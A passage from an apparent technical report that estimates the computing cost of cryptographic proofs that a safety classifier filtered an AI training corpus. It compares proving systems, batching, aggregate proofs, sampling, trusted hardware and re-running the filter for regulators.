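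Underusing the GPU is a bigger danger. zkLLM reportedly needed 15.8 seconds to prove GPT-2. Xia and colleagues infer that a rival system's test on the same model used 32 tokens. If zkLLM's input was the same length, its proof took about 4,000 picoseconds per parameter and token, 130 times as long as for the 13-billion-parameter model. The effect is smaller for FlashProve, whose 59 seconds for a single request works out to 3.6 picoseconds per parameter and token instead of 0.56.

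A developer can avoid this by proving enough documents together to fill the card. A batch of 80 documents has about a quarter more intermediate values than the smallest workload in Solberg's main tests, so Sable's rates per lookup should roughly apply, though they would not apply to documents proved one at a time.

A reasonable range for the reference corpus is therefore 62,000 to 700,000 GPU-hours, most likely around 400,000. This is 0.22 to 2.5 GPU-seconds per document, below the three to nine seconds at which proving the blocklist would become worthwhile.

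Better software might lower these figures somewhat. Solberg cut the time for his smallest workload from 134 seconds to 92.5, mainly by removing delays between the processor and the graphics card. He estimates from a count of the necessary operations that 38 seconds is possible. But the card is already busy for about 90% of the main proving pass, and several of his other attempts to speed it up failed. Another fifty-fold gain would need a new kind of proof or new hardware.

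### The four cases side by side

Let n be the number of documents, each with 1,000 tokens. The other quantities in the table are:

- c, the GPU time to prove the classifier on one document: 0.22 to 2.5 seconds
- p and v, the size and checking time of a proof for one document: 0.47 to 7 megabytes and 0.5 to 9 seconds, scaled down from FlashProve
- P and V, the same for a proof that covers 80 documents: 142 megabytes and 20 seconds, based on Sable
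- r, the GPU time to prove that a verifier accepted one of these larger proofs: 6 to 13 seconds, counting only the hashing.

The sample is large enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10,000 wrongly passed documents, which takes about 3n/10,000 draws.

| | Separate proofs | Batches of 80 | One aggregate proof | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prover time** | cn | cn | cn + rn/80 | 3cn/10,000 |
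| 10^12 tokens | 62,000 to 700,000 GPU-hours | 62,000 to 700,000 GPU-hours | 83,000 to 750,000 GPU-hours | 19 to 210 GPU-hours |
| 15 × 10^12 tokens | 0.9 to 10.5 million GPU-hours | 0.9 to 10.5 million GPU-hours | 1.2 to 11 million GPU-hours | 280 to 3,200 GPU-hours |
| **Proof size** | pn | Pn/80 | constant | 3pn/10,000 |
| 10^12 tokens | 0.47 to 7 PB | 1.8 PB | 1 to 4 MB | 0.14 to 2.1 TB |
| 15 × 10^12 tokens | 7 to 105 PB | 27 PB | 1 to 4 MB | 2.1 to 32 TB |
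| **Checking time** | vn | Vn/80 | constant | 3vn/10,000 |
| 10^12 tokens | 140,000 to 2.5 million core-hours | 70,000 core-hours | under a second | 42 to 750 core-hours |
| 15 × 10^12 tokens | 2.1 to 38 million core-hours | 1 million core-hours | under a second | 630 to 11,000 core-hours |

The table uses the same c throughout, although small batches would put c towards the upper end of its range for separate proofs. The aggregate proof's size and checking time come from Abbaszadeh and colleagues and from Akgül and colleagues, who measured final proofs for training runs.

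At $3 per GPU-hour, proving that the classifier ran on the whole reference corpus would cost between $190,000 and $2.1 million. For the larger corpus, the proof would cost $2.8 million to $32 million and take 10,000 GPUs 4 to 44 days. FlashProve would also need about 900 commitments to the weights, because each covers only about 16 million requests. One machine could make them all in 25 days, even for a model as large as Maverick. These figures assume that the larger corpus has more documents of the same length. If the extra tokens came from books, attention would raise the cost per token.

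Separate proofs scale worst for the verifier. For 15 × 10^12 tokens, just downloading them over a 10-gigabit connection would take her between two months and almost three years. zkLLM's proofs are compact, at under 200 kilobytes even for a 13-billion-parameter model, but zkLLM is about fifty times slower.

The aggregate proof's advantage over batches in the table depends on how many people want to check it. Merging the batches takes 21,000 to 46,000 GPU-hours, or $63,000 to $138,000. Checking all the batches directly takes 70,000 core-hours, or about $2,800 at four cents per core-hour. On computing cost alone, merging pays off only once there are about 20 to 50 verifiers. Sable's verifier could also be faster. It takes 18.8 seconds on the smallest workload, with only 1.3 of those seconds in compiled code, and Solberg expects a fully compiled version to take a few seconds. At three seconds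 per batch, merging would need at least 150 verifiers to pay for itself.

A single regulator might therefore accept 12.5 million batch proofs, if she can receive 1.8 petabytes of data, which takes 17 days over the same connection. She would have to combine the batches' Merkle roots and counts herself, which is easy. Batch proofs sent to a verifier must also be zero-knowledge, and Sable's are not. For the public, or for many governments, one aggregate proof is better.

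The number of documents the verifier must sample depends on how she states her goal. To find at least one of 10,000 bad documents, she needs 300,000 draws in the smaller corpus and 4.5 million in the larger one. If she instead wants to detect bad documents that make up one in 100,000 of the corpus, 300,000 draws are enough at either size, but a developer could then hide 150,000 bad documents in the larger corpus at the same risk of being caught as hiding 10,000 in the smaller one.

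Batching and merging also work for samples. The developer could batch 300,000 sampled documents into 3,750 proofs, which would take 21 core-hours to check. Merging the proofs would reduce them to a few megabytes and take another 6 to 14 GPU-hours. Each proof would also have to show that its documents come from the positions drawn for the sample.

### Compared with the cost of training

Running a network takes about two operations per parameter per token. Training takes about six, because the program also has to work backward through the network to find how each weight should change. If the classifier has Nc parameters, the trained model has Nm, and proving takes a times as long as running the classifier, then

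proving cost / training cost = (a × 2Nc) / (6Nm) = a × Nc / (3 × Nm).

The number of tokens cancels out, so the ratio is the same for both corpora. The formula assumes that the developer trains on the corpus once and that the GPUs do training and plain classification equally efficiently.

The value of a depends on the program used for comparison. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's software for running Qwen2.5-32B, but about 90 times as long as a standard program running an 8-bit floating-point version. FlashProve's overhead was a factor of 72, or 94 under heavy load. A range of 50 to 95 therefore covers the measurements on large models at full load.

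It doesn't cover the small classifier. Running that classifier without a proof takes only 400 GPU-hours at the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached in training, so a proof that takes 400,000 GPU-hours has an overhead of 1,000 times. The full range of 62,000 to 700,000 GPU-hours corresponds to overheads of 155 to 1,750 times.

| Trained model | Parameters used per token | a = 50 | a = 95 | a = 1,000 |
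|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dense model | 405 billion | 1.6% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16 billion | 42% | 79% | 8 times |
| Small dense model | 7 billion | 95% | 181% | 19 times |

The top row, with its low percentages, is the most favourable case. Maverick has almost as many total parameters as the large dense model but uses far fewer per token, so training takes much less compute and the proof takes more relative to training. A developer of such a model might hesitate even at an overhead of 50.

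The ratio of proving cost to training cost falls when the developer uses the corpus more than once. Training for two passes halves it. A developer that trains a family of models on one corpus needs only one proof for all of them and can assign most of its cost to the largest model. A developer that trains only a 7-billion-parameter model could prove that the classifier ran on a sample of 300,000 documents for at most 1% of the training cost.

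Proving time grows more slowly than classifier size. At Sable's measured rates, a classifier with 32.5 billion parameters would take 4.3 to 6.8 million GPU-hours on the reference corpus, roughly 11 to 17 times the most likely estimate for a classifier with 1/81 as many parameters. Shrinking a classifier is therefore a poor way to save proving time, especially if the smaller one misses more hazards.

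### The view that such proofs are impractical

Many researchers consider proofs about large models too computationally demanding to use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, estimate that proving training has an overhead factor of about 500,000. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, call the burden on the prover in existing systems "prohibitive". *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes proofs as thousands of times slower than plain inference, based on zkLLM.

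The most recent of these assessments, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), reviews twenty ways to govern AI models in use. Ansari writes that proofs for frontier models have an overhead "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability". He rates them as needing research and development, meaning roughly five to ten years of work, though he notes that demonstrations exist for small models.

With an overhead of 500,000, the reference corpus would take 200 million GPU-hours, which is 10,000 GPUs running for about 2.3 years at a cost of about $600 million. That overhead is for training, where the prover has to account for the backward pass and for weights that change at every step. A full proof would not be worth pursuing if the same overhead applied to a filter, but a filter only runs forward, with fixed weights, and the developer can choose an integer classifier that suits the proof. The 500,000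 figure also predates FlashProve and Sable, and is nearly 300 times the highest overhead estimated here for the classifier.

Ansari writes about live services, where each response needs a proof and users notice the delay. He published his review in September 2026, less than two months before Anthropic released FlashProve. Even so, he may be right about the overhead, which is three orders of magnitude if the classifier's proof takes 1,000 times as long as its plain run. That overhead is acceptable only because the plain run costs about $1,200 and a developer can wait weeks for a proof about a corpus.

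The sceptics' stronger argument is that no team has built the full system. The estimates assume a fast prover for a small encoder that keeps the documents hidden, and the aggregate proof also needs a complete recursive layer. Published systems supply parts of this, but a combined system could take longer to run than the total of the parts' separate running times.

### Secure hardware and re-running the filter

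Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that runs a program and signs a report of what it ran with a key the manufacturer built in. A developer could run the filter there and publish a signed statement that a program with a given fingerprint read the documents under one Merkle root and produced the other. Xia and colleagues call this approach fast. Even if it doubled the running time, filtering the reference corpus would take only 800 GPU-hours, and anyone could check the signature almost instantly.

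In exchange, the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design, and trust that the developer, who has the chip in its own building, hasn't broken into it. According to noze, Nvidia's claimed protections for the H100 don't extend to sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari expects secure hardware to be ready for checking AI services in two to three years, but finds none of his twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Baker and colleagues add that a state may not trust the other side's chip suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing.

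A domestic regulator could reasonably accept these risks. Rival governments probably couldn't, at least until outsiders have tested the hardware much more thoroughly.

Baker and colleagues also propose small computing clusters that both sides guard physically. This suits a filter unusually well because it needs so little computation. The integer classifier would need about 670 GPU-hours for the reference corpus, or three and a half days on a machine with eight GPUs, and the text fits on a few disks. The larger corpus would take about 52 days on the same machine, or less with more machines. Both sides would inspect the hardware, the developer would load the corpus and the classifier, and only the Merkle roots and the counts would leave the room. The two sides would still have to agree that the hardware has no hidden transmitter or altered circuits, and Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof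 enclosures among the problems that still need work.

If several parties are allowed to see the data, each can run the filter and compare results. Xia and colleagues note that only one party has to be honest. Suppose two companies run the same integer classifier and each builds a Merkle tree of its verdicts. If the roots differ, the companies compare the two halves of the tree, then the halves of a half that differs, and so on, reaching a disputed document in about 30 steps. A referee then runs the classifier on that document alone. The two full runs take at most about 1,340 GPU-hours, but both companies need the documents and the classifier's weights.

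An auditor with access to both can also check the arithmetic without repeating it. *Maverick* (2026) describes a system, unrelated to the Llama model of that name, in which the client first prepares a random combination of the rows of each weight matrix. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, she can then test a claimed product with about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million, and the server only has to run the model. However, she needs the result of every matrix product. For the reference classifier, that is roughly 390,000 numbers per token, or more than an exabyte for the whole corpus. The method could help an auditor with little computing power check a few documents, but for a full corpus, running the classifier again would be easier.
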